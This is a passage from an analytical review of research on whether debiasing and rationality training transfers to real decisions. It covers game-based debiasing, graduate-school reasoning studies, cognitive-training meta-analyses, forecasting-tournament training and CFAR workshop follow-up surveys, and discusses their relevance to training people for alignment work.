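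These effects are not comparable with the g of 0.26 from the classroom trials, because Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group and instead measured change from people's own earlier scores. Some of that change may come from having taken the test before. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) summarises a later trial of several such games, in which people who watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though by less than people who played the games. Random assignment does show that the game reduced bias more than the video in the first experiment, but the game took twice as long, so the extra time may explain the difference, rather than the feedback.

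In the first experiment, the researchers also tested near transfer by measuring six forms of confirmation bias, of which the game taught only three. Players at first improved about equally on the taught forms (0.78) and the untaught ones (0.79). Eight weeks later, the gains were 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones. The improvement on forms that players had never practised is encouraging. But it is strange that the gains shrank less on the untaught forms, and without an untrained group it is hard to know how much of either gain came from the game.

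Confirmation bias and representativeness both fell after an hour-long game but hardly at all in the classroom trials. The drop in representativeness was more than a standard deviation in the second experiment. Measuring people against their own earlier scores probably explains part of the disagreement, and the choice of test may explain some of it too. The measure of feeling less biased than others is also doubtful, because people who have just spent an hour hearing that everyone is biased can easily rate themselves as more biased without reasoning any better.

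Right after training, people who had watched the video were better than the players at naming the biases and telling them apart, but in the first experiment the players committed them less. Testing people only on the definitions in that experiment would have made the video look like the better way to reduce bias.

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that either measured debiasing at least two weeks after training or tested whether it carried over to realistic situations outside the training. Only 12 studies qualified, 11 of them on training with games or videos. One study tested transfer, by hiding the test in a business case. They concluded that there is too little evidence that such training will substantially improve real-life decisions.

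That conclusion is fair, but the count of one in twelve comes from a narrow search. The search covered only papers with "debiasing" or "bias mitigation" in the title or abstract. The review also left out studies of better reasoning in general, including much of the older work on teaching statistics, and six studies that had tested only near transfer. The low count is therefore evidence that few researchers have looked for far transfer under those terms, not that many looked and failed to find it.

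The twelve studies also barely test the skills that matter most here. Only one, by Aczel and colleagues, covers overconfidence. It compared two kinds of training. One taught people to define biases and counter them, and the other taught them to spot the same bias across situations that looked different. Four weeks later, only the second kind had an effect, and only on a combined score for four statistical errors. No single bias, including overconfidence, had changed significantly. About 58% of the people who had practised spotting statistical errors across situations remembered deciding something differently because of the training, compared with 32% of those who had learned definitions. People's memories of their own decisions are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people need separate practice at recognising biases.

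### Two years of graduate school

Even if rules of reasoning are hard to teach in an hour, people may learn them over years of work in a field that uses them. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested this idea in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988). At the University of Michigan, they gave a reasoning test to graduate students of psychology, chemistry, medicine and law, some in their first year and others in their third, then retested many of the first-years two years later.

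Many of the questions had nothing to do with the students' courses. One involved the kind of claim that policy analysts often meet. A mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since he took office. Students had to pick the fact that would most damage this defence, which was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size.

Psychology students improved a great deal on such questions about statistics and evidence, and medical students improved substantially, but law and chemistry students did not. Law, medicine and psychology students got better at a kind of conditional logic, such as working out which passengers' forms an airport official must check to enforce a vaccination rule. Chemistry students again showed no gain. All four groups improved slightly in verbal reasoning, so the chemists had not simply stopped learning.

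Lehman and his colleagues attribute the pattern to what students practise in each field. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence and causes that are hard to separate. Lawyers often work with permissions and obligations, which follow the same logic as the airport question. Early training in chemistry deals mostly with causes that always have the same effect, so chemists have little need for either set of rules.

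The students had chosen their fields, and half of the Michigan chemists in the third-year sample did not take part, mostly because they had left the programme. But the gains appeared in the same people over time. In a separate check, 129 medical students took the test twice within about six weeks and their scores did not rise, so familiarity with the test does not explain the gains.

In a partial repeat at the University of California, Los Angeles, first-year students in the social branches of psychology got 40.5% of the statistical and methodological questions right, and third-years got 64.2%. In the branches closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology, third-years got 36.1% and first-years 47.4%, a difference that could be chance. Lehman and colleagues note that both kinds of psychologist learn the formal rules, but they think the social branches provide far more practice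 in applying them to everyday events. That would matter to course designers, but the evidence comes from one university and groups of between 8 and 17 students, and the first-years and third-years were different people.

This is some of the best evidence that people can learn a rule in one subject and use it in another. It also suggests that skill in a demanding technical subject does not by itself make someone good at weighing messy evidence. But these students spent two years immersed in their field, and the test was multiple-choice. Someone who picks the neighbouring cities from a list might not have thought to look them up without it.

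### Chess, music and memory training

The most discouraging research on transfer concerns cognitive training rather than lessons in reasoning. Cognitive training has people do mentally demanding tasks in the hope of improving their minds in general. The tasks include playing chess, learning an instrument and practising working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while using them. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses of such programmes, with nearly 22,000 participants in total.

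Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks. The average gain was 0.30, or 0.19 when the team counted only trials with active control groups and corrected for unpublished results. An active control group does another engaging, demanding activity, so that its members also expect to improve. Far transfer, to skills such as reasoning and language, fell from 0.12 to 0.01 after the same two steps. When the team required active controls, the gain from music training fell from 0.19 to 0.03 and the gain from chess fell from 0.13 to 0.05, though only three of the chess studies had active controls. A separate analysis, Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that gains on memory tests were proportional to how closely the test resembled the training.

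Gobet and Sala (2023) conclude in *Cognitive training* that the overall effect of far transfer is null, with little or no real difference between types of training, and call this conclusion "crystal-clear". However, *Near and far transfer* reanalyses the data behind a later review by Sala and Gobet and reports a significant effect of musical training. It criticises the review for not separating near from far transfer consistently. Disputes over that distinction are hard to settle, but the effects in this one are small.

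These results bear only partly on rationality training, because the two kinds of training are supposed to work in different ways. Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive Training* defines its subject as activities whose goal is to enhance general cognitive ability. Chess lessons, for example, are meant to help a child with mathematics by strengthening some general capacity, not by teaching her anything she can apply directly. By contrast, a student who learns to ask "compared with what?" can put that explicit question to a new subject, and can benefit without any gain in general ability. *The effects of statistical training on thinking about everyday problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) reports that brief lessons successfully taught an explicit rule of this kind, the law of large numbers.

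So the failure of chess lessons is strong evidence against the idea that any kind of hard thinking makes people better thinkers, but much weaker evidence against teaching rules. This is relevant to Arnold's plan to train people on physics puzzles. The plan resembles teaching rules if trainees work out which methods helped and practise using them elsewhere, but it is more like chess lessons if they mainly solve a lot of puzzles.

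In research on cognitive training, small apparent benefits disappeared when researchers gave the control group something demanding to do. Someone who has just finished a course on clear thinking may take more care over a reasoning test simply because she expects to do well. If the control group did nothing, that extra care would look like an effect of the lessons.

### What separates the large effects from the small

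Long practice cannot fully explain why some lessons had larger effects than others. Bishop and colleagues cite an introductory psychology course that also spent a semester teaching students to tell correlation from causation, with effects of about 0.5 to 0.6, well below their own 0.91. Yet a one-hour game produced changes of more than one standard deviation. Practice probably does affect how long the learning lasts.

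Lessons in simple rules seem to work better. Bishop's students learned every rule from the same teacher in the same semester, yet the effect on sunk costs was more than twice the effect on causation. The sunk-cost rule is simply to ignore money you can't get back, while the causal rule requires judging how strong a piece of evidence is. Confirmation bias may be harder still because there is no single rule to learn. A person has to notice that she favours a belief, think of what would count against it, and look for that evidence.

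Practising on varied cases may also help. Bishop's students, the social psychologists in Los Angeles and the people in Aczel's more successful group all practised on problems that differed on the surface, but those three comparisons also involve many other differences. Bishop and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether their course worked because of the mixed practice, the public commitment, the rhymes or the wish for a good grade. Researchers could test the effect of variety by teaching two groups the same rules for the same number of hours, one with varied cases and the other with similar ones.

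The largest effects are probably explained more by the tests' resemblance to the lessons than by any of these factors. They come from studies in which the same researchers designed both the training and the test, and Bishop's test was almost a direct request for the rule. In the children's memory studies, the gain shrank as the test grew less like the training. The main exception is the study by Lehman and colleagues, which used questions that looked nothing like a graduate seminar, but the training there lasted two years.

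The result on opportunity costs may be the most useful of these for alignment work, because that rule is closely related to the skill of comparing plans. Sixteen months after the course, trained students still saw that a promised 8% annual return is little reason to choose an investment strategy if no alternatives are mentioned. Noticing that alternatives are missing is very useful in a meeting about a grant or a bill. Coming up with good ones is a different skill, and Willingham would expect it to depend on how much a person knows about the subject.

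## Trials closer to real work: hidden tests, risk analysts and forecasters

Students who have just finished a course on bias can guess what a reasoning test is about, so the test itself can cue them to use what they learned. Daniel Kahneman said in 2018 that very long training might get people to reason when something cues them, but "unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues" (quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*).

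Researchers can remove the hint by hiding the test. If people do better on a problem they don't know is a test of their training, they must have noticed for themselves that the training applied, and they can't have been trying to please the researchers.

In a 1986 study, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett asked people why a businesswoman who returns to a restaurant after a superb first meal is usually disappointed. The statistical answer is that one meal is a small sample, so the first was probably lucky. Only 5% of students who had never taken college statistics gave this kind of answer. In another version, the diner was a businessman in Japan who couldn't read the menu and ordered by dropping a pencil on it. Half of the untrained students who got that version mentioned chance. The pencil hint made people more likely to think of chance, but it didn't make their statistical answers any better.

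### A telephone survey about sport

The same researchers then hid a test inside an opinion poll. They picked 193 men at random from the class list of an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, and telephoned half in the first week of term and the other half in the last. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sport and opened with real opinion questions, such as what colleges should do about recruiting violations. None of the students voiced any suspicion.

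One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical explanation is that the award goes to someone who has just had an exceptional year, and exceptional years are partly luck. The share of students who gave a statistical explanation rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. Another question was why the best batting average two weeks into a season is around .450, when nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. On that question, the share rose from 50% to 70%.

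The course made no difference on two other questions. One was whether the better of two squash players should prefer a one-point or a five-point tie-breaker. The answer again depends on sample size, because a longer tie-breaker leaves less room for luck. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for this failure.

Because the timing of each student's call was random, the gains are good evidence that people can use a rule outside the classroom without being prompted to use it. The gains were modest, though. Coders rated 12% of the statistical answers to the rookie question as good at the start of term and 38% at the end, so the share of all students who gave a good statistical answer rose from about 2% to about 14%. By then the students had had a whole term of statistics and were still taking the course. The caller also asked them the question, whereas someone at work would have to think to ask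 why last year's star performer had slipped.

### The racing case

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes a hidden test of debiasing training at HEC Paris, a business school. The researchers offered free training to 318 graduate students, and all but two signed up. The students played the missing-neighbour game from Morewedge's earlier laboratory experiments for 80 to 100 minutes.

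The game teaches people to test a belief by looking for evidence against it. In one exercise, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour has turned out well, and the player wants to know whether the honey was the reason. Leaving out the honey and keeping everything else the same is a better test than baking another cake with honey, which is the tempting choice.

Separately, in one of their regular classes, the students each worked through a business case about a motor-racing team. The student leads the team and must either race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a cost that is significant and certain. If failure is unlikely, the payoffs favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only someone who compares the two can see that the engine is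 almost certain to fail in the cold forecast for race day. The case mirrors NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in 1986, which killed its crew of seven.

The researchers hid the connection between the class and the game well. The case wasn't on the syllabus, different staff ran the game and the class, and nobody linked the two. The researchers also renamed and altered the case so that students couldn't find the solution online.

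After dropping students who might have known the case already, they had 290. Of these, 182 had played the game before the class and 108 had not. The worse choice was to race, and 58.8% of the trained students made it, compared with 72.2% of the untrained. The relative reduction is

(72.2 − 58.8) ÷ 72.2 ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. The abstract as first printed gave 29%, which doesn't fit the paper's own percentages. The Association for Psychological Science's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%, but the society's news item, *Debiasing Your Decisions*, still has the old figure.

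In absolute terms the gap was 13 percentage points, so the game changed the decision of roughly one in seven or eight students who played it. That would be an excellent result for an hour and a half of training. But the estimate is imprecise. If 72.2% is about right for untrained students, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to about 26 points.

Students chose a session from those offered over 20 days, and they counted as trained if they happened to play before their class took the case rather than after it. This is weaker than random assignment because better-organised students may have booked earlier. The 108 untrained students also included 22 who had signed up for a session but not turned up, although leaving them out made no real difference to the result.

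There is one sign that the groups differed. Right after the case, the students answered three questions from the cognitive reflection test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Trained students averaged 2.44 correct answers and untrained students 2.18 (d = 0.28). The game may have made people more reflective, or more reflective people may have played earlier. The difference probably doesn't explain the main result, because scores didn't predict who chose to race, and the effect of training barely changed when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for scores, grades, gender, work experience and English.

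A comparison of students who played at nearly the same time is more reassuring, because students who booked sessions a few days apart are probably much alike. Among the 94 who played within three days before or after the case, 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained chose to race.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Of the 125 trained students who took the case within 11 days of playing, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of the other 57, who took it at least 43 days after playing. Chance could easily produce that difference, so Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect had not faded. But chance could also produce the 9-point gap between those 57 students and the untrained ones. The sessions ran for only 20 days, so they must have ended before the later group took the case. That group's untrained comparison students therefore came mostly from other classes,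 which may have differed in other ways.

It's also unclear what the game changed. Two coders who didn't know which students had trained counted the arguments in everyone's written explanations. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than the others did (1.45 vs. 2.07) but hardly more against it (1.23 vs. 1.08), and they didn't use the temperature any more often. This is odd, because temperature is the key to the case, and someone who had learned to look for contrary evidence should have found it there.

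The game may have made students warier of a tempting bet without improving their reasoning. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't account for the effect, but they used a single case in which the right answer was to pull out, so greater caution could still explain the result. It would help to add a similar case in which the warning signs turn out to be weak and the team should race. Bishop and colleagues did something like this when they mixed sound arguments with faulty ones.

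Even so, this is the most encouraging result so far for anyone who wants to train people for alignment work. It concerns confirmation bias, which hardly fell in the classroom trials, and the students had no reminder. The decision also resembles one that an AI company's safety staff might face when a launch date is approaching and nobody has yet compared the worrying test results. Making that comparison was easier in the racing case than it would be at work, since both graphs came in the same packet.

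### National risk analysts

Experts such as policy analysts might gain less from training than business students, or be less willing to accept it. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested this on people whose forecasts governments use. Every five years, a country's experts estimate the likelihood and impact of threats such as floods, pandemics and terrorism. The study included 71 analysts at the closing conference of one such exercise, in a European country that the researchers agreed not to name. It also included 118 master's students on risk-related courses. The main results come from the 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both tests.

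Participants filled in a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute scripted lecture on biases, worked through the racing case as a group, and then filled in a second questionnaire. The racing case, which had been the hidden test in Paris, was now part of the lesson. The questionnaires used two kinds of problem. In one, people chose which cards to turn over to check a rule, and in the other, they chose how to test what had caused an outcome, as with the honey in the cake. Some problems had everyday subjects, while others followed the same pattern but were about national risks.

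Both groups showed less confirmation bias after the training, and the analysts improved about as much as the students. The drop works out to roughly a third of a standard deviation. The paper also reports much larger statistics for the drop, but these seem to measure how well people's first scores predicted their second. Even at their best, the analysts still showed confirmation bias on more than a third of the problems, and the students on more than 45%.

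No group took both questionnaires without the training, so some of the gain may come from having seen similar puzzles an hour earlier. Half of each group took the two sets of questions in the opposite order, which rules out an easier second set as the explanation but doesn't rule out practice. People also knew they were being tested, and they took the test straight after the lesson.

The analysts had started out less biased than the students, on everyday subjects as well as on risk. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had predicted an advantage only on risk. They take the result as evidence that experience reduces bias more broadly than earlier research suggested, which would support transfer. But a ministry had selected these analysts, and it may well have picked people who already reasoned carefully. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and English, but they couldn't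 adjust for the qualities that led the ministry to choose these analysts.

The participants were very similar to the people governance training is for, but the tasks were much less like their work and didn't include writing a memo or estimating the chance of a flood. The training took place at a conference marking the publication of the national assessment, too late to affect it, so the study can't show whether less biased analysts would have produced a better one. The researchers could test this by training a random half of the analysts at the start of the next five-year exercise and comparing the two groups' forecasts.

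### A popular method that did not help

Intelligence agencies have long taught structured methods to counter the same bias. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the plausible explanations, marks in a grid how well each one fits each piece of evidence, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method closely resembles testing one's own hypotheses and comparing several options, two of the skills that rationality trainers teach.

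*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort. One group had recently learned this method and used it in the experiment, while the other used no particular method. Both groups judged the probability of several hypotheses from the same evidence. The group that used the method was better at telling which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate.

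Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. The average error fell by 61%.

This was one task, and the method might do better on a messier problem where people tend to forget an explanation. But the result is a reason to be cautious about skills such as double crux and plan comparison, which sound just as sensible and have been tested less. It also suggests that a policy team that wants better probabilities might try averaging its members' estimates before paying for a course. Averaging requires several people's numerical estimates on the same question, so it can't help a researcher who is still working out what to ask.

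### An hour of training for forecasters

The trials with the best outcome measure come from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. One of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, built experiments into its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. All the volunteers had degrees, and nearly two thirds had done postgraduate study.

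A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Suppose a forecaster put the chance at 70%, which leaves 30% for his staying. He resigned in November 2011, so the Brier score is

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

If he had stayed, the score would have been 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A forecast of 90% would have scored 0.02 if right and 1.62 if wrong. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The tournament used the original form of the score, which adds the squared errors for every outcome, so scores on yes-or-no questions are double those from the simpler formula given earlier.

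The training took about 45 minutes in the first year and was never meant to take more than an hour. Forecasters learned to start from a comparison class by asking how often similar events had happened. They also learned to average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for overconfidence and other biases.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports results for people who forecast alone over all four years. Each group had 97 to 205 members. The effect sizes in the last column come from scores adjusted for question difficulty.

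| Year | Average Brier score, untrained | Average Brier score, trained | Reported improvement | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

Trained forecasters did better every year. The gain in accuracy is small. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would score 0.42 by always assigning a 54% probability to the outcome that occurred, and 0.38 by assigning it 56%. But the lesson took less than an hour, its effect lasted through forecasting seasons of eight to ten months, and the effect sizes are at least as large as the average from the classroom trials. The training also couldn't have taught the answers, because the events hadn't happened yet.

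Chang and colleagues left out everyone who had answered 30 or fewer questions in a year, which weakens the result a little. Trained forecasters attempted fewer questions in the first year, so the exclusion may have removed more of the less motivated people from the trained group and made training look more effective than it was. However, Mellers and colleagues analysed nearly all of that year's 1,593 forecasters outside the prediction markets and also found that training helped.

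The results for new recruits were also weaker. Among people in their first year of the tournament, training improved scores by 10% in year 2, 3% in year 3 and 7% in year 4, and none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. But all three were positive and two were close to significance, so training probably did help newcomers. Training improved returning forecasters' scores by 13% in year 2 and 9% in year 3. They had taken the training more than once, but they had also chosen to come back, so the larger gains may partly reflect who returned.

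Untrained forecasters who came back for another year, after months of seeing their own scores, did not do measurably better than untrained newcomers. This counts against the idea that feedback alone teaches people to think well, at least when it comes this slowly. Questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days.

Training may have worked partly by making people more diligent. In the first year, trained forecasters made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for the untrained, and people who updated more often were more accurate. But the effect of training remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often people updated and when they first answered.

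In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles lay behind their explanations. Forecasts that cited a comparison class were the most accurate. This doesn't prove that comparison classes caused the accuracy, since people may have cited them on questions where a good one was easy to find. Only 580 of 6,714 explanations, or about one in twelve, cited a comparison class, even though the forecasters had learned the principle and had a box on the screen to remind them of it.

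Even in this trial, the website prompted participants for a percentage every time, about an event that someone else had defined and given a deadline. The trial shows that a short lesson can improve forecasts on new subjects for months, but not that the same people would put odds on their own plans at work or know which questions to ask.

That is enough for some jobs, such as grant-making. Grant-makers can easily ask whether a project will meet its goals by a certain date, and the tournament studied by Chang and colleagues is fairly direct evidence that training helps with such questions. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments* calls their study "especially compelling" and describes a calibration game that the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of AI safety work, had commissioned to train its staff.

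### Teams and selection

Training had the smallest effect of the three interventions that Mellers and colleagues tested. The table groups average Brier scores from the second year by when people made the forecast, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
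| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 0.03, and working in a team lowered the scores of untrained people by 0.07. Team members shared news articles and questioned each other's reasons, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. The team effect includes some instruction, because team members learned how to criticise constructively and hold each other to high standards of evidence. That is arguably rationality training too, but people can use it only with colleagues.

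The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, about the top 2%, and the researchers put them in five teams of twelve. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that they kept their lead two years in a row. If luck had put them at the top, they should have slipped back towards the average in the second year.

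Superforecasters' scores can't show how much elite teams add, because nobody assigned people to those teams at random. Superforecasters were more skilled to begin with, had each other's help, and worked far harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes the best forecasters as open-minded, good at spotting patterns and well informed about politics. They also thought of forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice and constant attention to the news, and an hour's lesson can supply little of this.

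An organisation that needs accurate forecasts would therefore probably gain more by finding people with a good record and letting them work together than by training everyone. But it needs a long record to select on, because even good forecasters sometimes do badly by chance. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would turn deadly in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed quietly. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The tournament scored 199 questions in its first two years, so one surprise made little difference to the averages. A policy team that makes three or four big bets in two years could easily conclude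 from such a surprise that its training had done harm.

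## Follow-up studies of rationality workshops

The forecasters' lesson took less than an hour and dealt with a single task. CFAR's workshops lasted four days or more, covered many techniques, and aimed to help people with whatever they cared about. CFAR has tried twice to measure a workshop's effects a year later, first with a small randomised trial in 2012 and then with an uncontrolled study of a larger group who attended in 2014 and 2015.

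### The 2012 trial

CFAR randomized admission to its summer 2012 workshops for some applicants. It admitted 15 and used 17 as controls, surveying both groups beforehand and about a year later. Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly rise. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR research associate Dan Keys, reports that the trial found gains in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, which is the tendency to see problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them.

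If the workshops had a true effect of d = 0.3, a trial this small would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight, so the flat results on income and happiness are weak evidence that nothing changed. The two gains are also doubtful, because CFAR measured many outcomes and a few could look good by chance.

CFAR also tried to measure thinking directly. Before the workshops, staff interviewed people about intellectual topics and scored the answers for epistemic rationality, the ability to form accurate beliefs. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR didn't repeat the interviews a year later. That was a reasonable decision, but the interviews came closer than anything else in the two studies to measuring the skill Salamon hoped to spread.

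Alongside the trial, CFAR surveyed participants' friends and recruited a comparison group from readers of LessWrong. Three years later, a member of that comparison group complained that CFAR had never reported the data, and said this made the new study harder to trust. Keys agreed that CFAR should have published the results. He said staff had thought the study too small to be informative, and that in retrospect this was a mistake. He promised to post the numbers soon, but CFAR does not seem to have published a full report.

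### One year after a workshop

The larger study covered people who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015. About a week before their workshop, 196 people filled in a survey, and 135 of them (69%) filled in another about a year later. Their average age was 27. CFAR decided against a control group because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Keys instead compared people's answers before and after the workshop, so d here is the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop.

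| Measure | Established scale or question? | d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | No | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | No | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | No | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | No | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | No | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | Yes | 0.24 | Yes |
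| Happiness | Yes | 0.19 | Yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | Yes | 0.19 | No |
| General self-efficacy | Yes | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | Yes | 0.13 | Yes |
| Income | No | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | No | 0.02 | No |
| Openness to experience | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| Hours worked | No | −0.10 | No |

Of the 24 measures in the full study, 13 improved significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one. So the participants probably did change, at least in how they described themselves. But the five largest gains all came from questions outside the established scales. Classroom trials showed a similar pattern, with the largest effects on tests the trainers had designed.

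For the measure with the largest gain, participants rated how often they plan the specific tasks in a project, think ahead about obstacles, find out how other people got on with similar projects, and finish what they start. Planning for obstacles rose most (d = 0.48) and was also the habit the workshop taught most directly. Finding out about other people's projects was the only one of the four that did not rise significantly. It is also the closest of the four to using a comparison class, the principle behind the most accurate forecasts in the tournament.

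Participants also reported finding a technique that helped them every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, people who had been to a CFAR workshop reported a useful new technique every 81 days, and other readers every 154 days. Most of that gap was probably a selection effect from who signs up, because people in the later study already reported one every 98 days before they attended.

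Participants' income and working hours did not change. A year is a short time to increase income, and many participants were students, although excluding the students made no difference. But participants felt like doing the task in front of them for 63% of their working time, up from 56% before the workshop.

The results on biases are close to useless, as Keys more or less admits. He gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody would see the same question twice. That left about 60 people in each group. He tested calibration, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it) and framing (answering differently when only the form of the question changes). Participants showed no significant bias on any of the three even before the workshop, so he could not have detected a reduction.

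The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but people often reply that they can't tell. Of the half tested before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of the half tested afterwards. With so few people, the true change could be anything from a drop of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 26.

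Keys writes that the study did not focus on people's epistemics or their impact on the world. Those two outcomes matter most for alignment work, so even a flawless version of the study would have provided little evidence about such work.

### Could something else explain the gains?

Keys discusses four ways in which the gains could be misleading, and answers each of them.

Participants may have given the answers that sounded good. Keys replies that they answered the same questions before and after the workshop, so any tendency to flatter themselves should largely cancel out. They also had a motive to look good beforehand, since they were describing themselves to the people about to teach them. This argument is weaker where the workshop changed participants' idea of a good answer. Someone who has spent four days hearing that she should plan for obstacles knows which answer is expected. Keys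 therefore puts less weight on the results for planning for obstacles and for seeing emotions as helpful, which is fair but weakens the evidence for the two largest effects in the study.

CFAR had sent surveys to two friends of each participant, before the workshop and about a year after it, and was finishing the data collection when the study appeared. Keys said he would report the results once he had analysed them, but CFAR does not seem to have published them. This is disappointing, because they would have shown whether anyone but the participants had noticed a difference.

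Dropout may also have inflated the gains, since people who got nothing from a workshop may be less likely to answer its survey. If the 61 people who didn't answer had not changed, the gain in approaches to projects would shrink from 0.45 to 0.31 and the gain in conscientiousness from 0.24 to 0.17. Keys thinks this is too pessimistic, though he grants that some of those people may have got worse. He looked at how quickly people had replied, since those who needed several reminders may resemble those who never answered. The first tenth to reply had improved far more than everyone else, but after that the gains hardly declined. CFAR also pressed people from the two latest workshops until 42 of 48 had answered, and their average gain was the same as in the whole sample. Dropout therefore probably explains little of the improvement.

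Participants might have improved without the workshop. Conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year in people's twenties, and average happiness doesn't rise. The time between the two surveys also varied from 190 to 564 days, and participants with longer gaps didn't gain more, as they should have if they had been improving steadily. This is good evidence against steady growth, but not against a sudden burst of it. Someone who has just resolved to sort out her life may book a workshop, find a better job and take up running in the same few months, and she would improve even if the workshop taught her nothing.

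The last threat is regression to the mean. If people book a workshop when their lives are going unusually badly, many will feel better a year later without help. Keys points out that many participants signed up months ahead, which gave them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff, without saying why, whether people tend to arrive at a high or a low point. On a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high), the five who replied answered +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2. They disagree about the direction, so their answers are weak evidence either way, and regression could easily produce the fall in people's sense of being stuck.

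Even if the workshops caused the gains, rationality skills may not have been responsible. Keys counts every effect of attending, including a new friend, a good conversation over dinner, and a changed self-image. In *The January 2013 CFAR workshop*, a participant reports a large and lasting benefit a year later, but warns that living near CFAR in Berkeley had brought many chances to stay in touch with it. Another participant wondered whether flying to California for a few unstructured days with similar people would have done as much. Friendships made at workshops can be very useful to a field that needs to recruit and keep people, but they are not skill transfer.

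### The dispute over what to measure

CFAR later adopted a measure closer to its mission. In May 2016 it surveyed its alumni, and staff judged from each person's answers whether the person was now on a high-impact path, whether that path was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Anyone who met all three conditions counted as an "increase in expected impact". Of the workshop participants who answered, 18% met all three.

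A LessWrong user was surprised that CFAR's 2017 impact report relied on this count and left out the standard psychological measures. The user argued that if the workshops greatly improved people's thinking, participants should become more conscientious, less neurotic and better at Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Keys replied that CFAR was still collecting measures like those in the 2015 study and would analyse them in large batches, since a single workshop had too few people. He had left them out of the impact report because a small average rise in conscientiousness was less informative about alumni's effect on the world.

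They disagreed most about the pattern test. Another commenter pointed out that nearly every attempt to raise this kind of intelligence by training had failed, which fits what Sala and colleagues found about chess and memory training. Keys added that someone could become a brilliant practical problem-solver without scoring any higher. The user answered that, in their experience, scores depend a good deal on being calm, and that a workshop might help people stay calm.

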